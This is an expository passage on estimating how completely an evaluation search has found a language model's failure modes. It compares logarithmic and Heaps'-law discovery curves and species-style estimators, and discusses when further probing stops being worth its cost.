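Checking the search against random probes works poorly for models that rarely fail. At a failure rate of 1%, 200 random probes produce about two failures, too few to estimate what share of the model's failures the search has covered. Getting 30 failures would take about 3,000 probes. Random probes from ordinary use will also rarely catch a failure mode that users almost never trigger, however serious it is.

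### Do new failure modes appear at a logarithmic rate?

A *discovery curve* shows how many distinct failure modes an evaluator has found after a given number of failures. An evaluator who knew the curve's shape could predict how many more failures it would take to find new modes.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, proposed one in May 2026. They argue that within a fixed use, such as reviewing one country's contracts with the same tools and standards, the number of named modes after $T$ failures is at most

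$$A + \sigma\ln T,$$

up to a ceiling set by that use. They take $\sigma$ to be about 1.85 for planning. If the true curve stays close to this limit, five more modes require about $e^{5/1.85} \approx 15$ times as many failures, and ten more require about 220 times as many.

The evidence for the formula is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues took published lists with roughly 8 to 20 categories, based on 10,000 to 300,000 failures, set $A$ to zero and solved for $\sigma$. Each list supplies only one point on a curve, and a rising curve of any shape could be fitted through one point. They acknowledge that nobody has published a plot of distinct modes against sample size for any catalogue of language-model errors.

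*Heaps' law*, a rival to the logarithmic rule, says that the number of different words in a text of length $T$ grows as $KT^b$, where $K$ is a constant and $b$ is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. If 10,000 failures reveal 17 modes, reaching 34 modes takes 100 million failures under the logarithmic rule and 40,000 under Heaps' law with $b = 0.5$.

The categories may not be what a developer means by failure modes either. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish between the labels that researchers choose and the underlying causes, which researchers can't observe directly. People who want a readable list will probably write one with a dozen or two entries, however many failures they collect.

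Discoveries in the VisionPsy-Nano search came in two bursts with a long gap between them, nothing like a smooth logarithmic curve. But this was one run of an adaptive search, so it doesn't refute a rule about failures sampled from a fixed pattern of use.

Owners of the existing catalogues could test the rule with little effort by drawing random subsets of their failures and counting the categories in each. With 17 categories after 10,000 failures, the logarithmic rule gives about 8 or 9 after 100 failures, while Heaps' law gives about 2.

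An evaluator can draw the same kind of curve, but a short one won't settle the matter. A random half of the travel model's 30 failures contains 8.6 of the 12 modes on average. Three kinds of curve fit this reasonably well:

| Assumed curve | Modes after 400 probes | Modes after about 200,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Species formula | 15 | 16 |
| Logarithmic | 15 | 46 |
| Heaps' law | 17 | 340 |

The forecasts are close when the sample doubles once, but they are useless after ten doublings. Ecologists normally extrapolate to no more than twice the original sample size, and evaluators should probably do the same.

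### Deciding when to stop

Within that range, the evaluator can use the estimates to work out what further probing would cost per new mode. If probes cost $2 each, another 200 random probes of the travel model would cost $400 and reveal about three new modes, or roughly $140 per mode. The 200 after that would probably reveal fewer than one, at more than $450 per mode, though this forecast is less certain. The evaluator can stop when finding the next mode would cost more than it is worth. It is worth spending more per mode on a model that might delete customers' data than on one that might misstate opening hours.

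In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider a limit on the rate of discovery, such as ten new branches of code per 15 minutes, and try to predict the future rate. A rate over a whole batch is steadier than the time since the last discovery, which can be long by chance. Even if every probe has a 2.5% chance of revealing a new mode, 100 probes will reveal none about 8% of the time.

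Another proposed signal is the point when the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. If all species are equally common, the number still missing is from then on no larger than the number seen once. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to test whether estimates of the total become reliable at that point in adaptive fuzzing, but they have no results yet. They will compare adaptive with random fuzzers and use artificial programs for which the true total is known.

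The signal can fail badly when some modes are much rarer than others. In the earlier example, one failure mode occurs on 0.91% of probes and nine others occur on 0.01% each. After 1,000 random probes, the common mode has probably appeared about nine times, and there is a 41% chance that none of the rare modes has appeared. In that case, no mode has appeared exactly once or twice, so both counts are zero. The next probe would have only a 0.09% chance of revealing a rare mode, so stopping might be sensible, but the list would contain only one of the ten failure modes.
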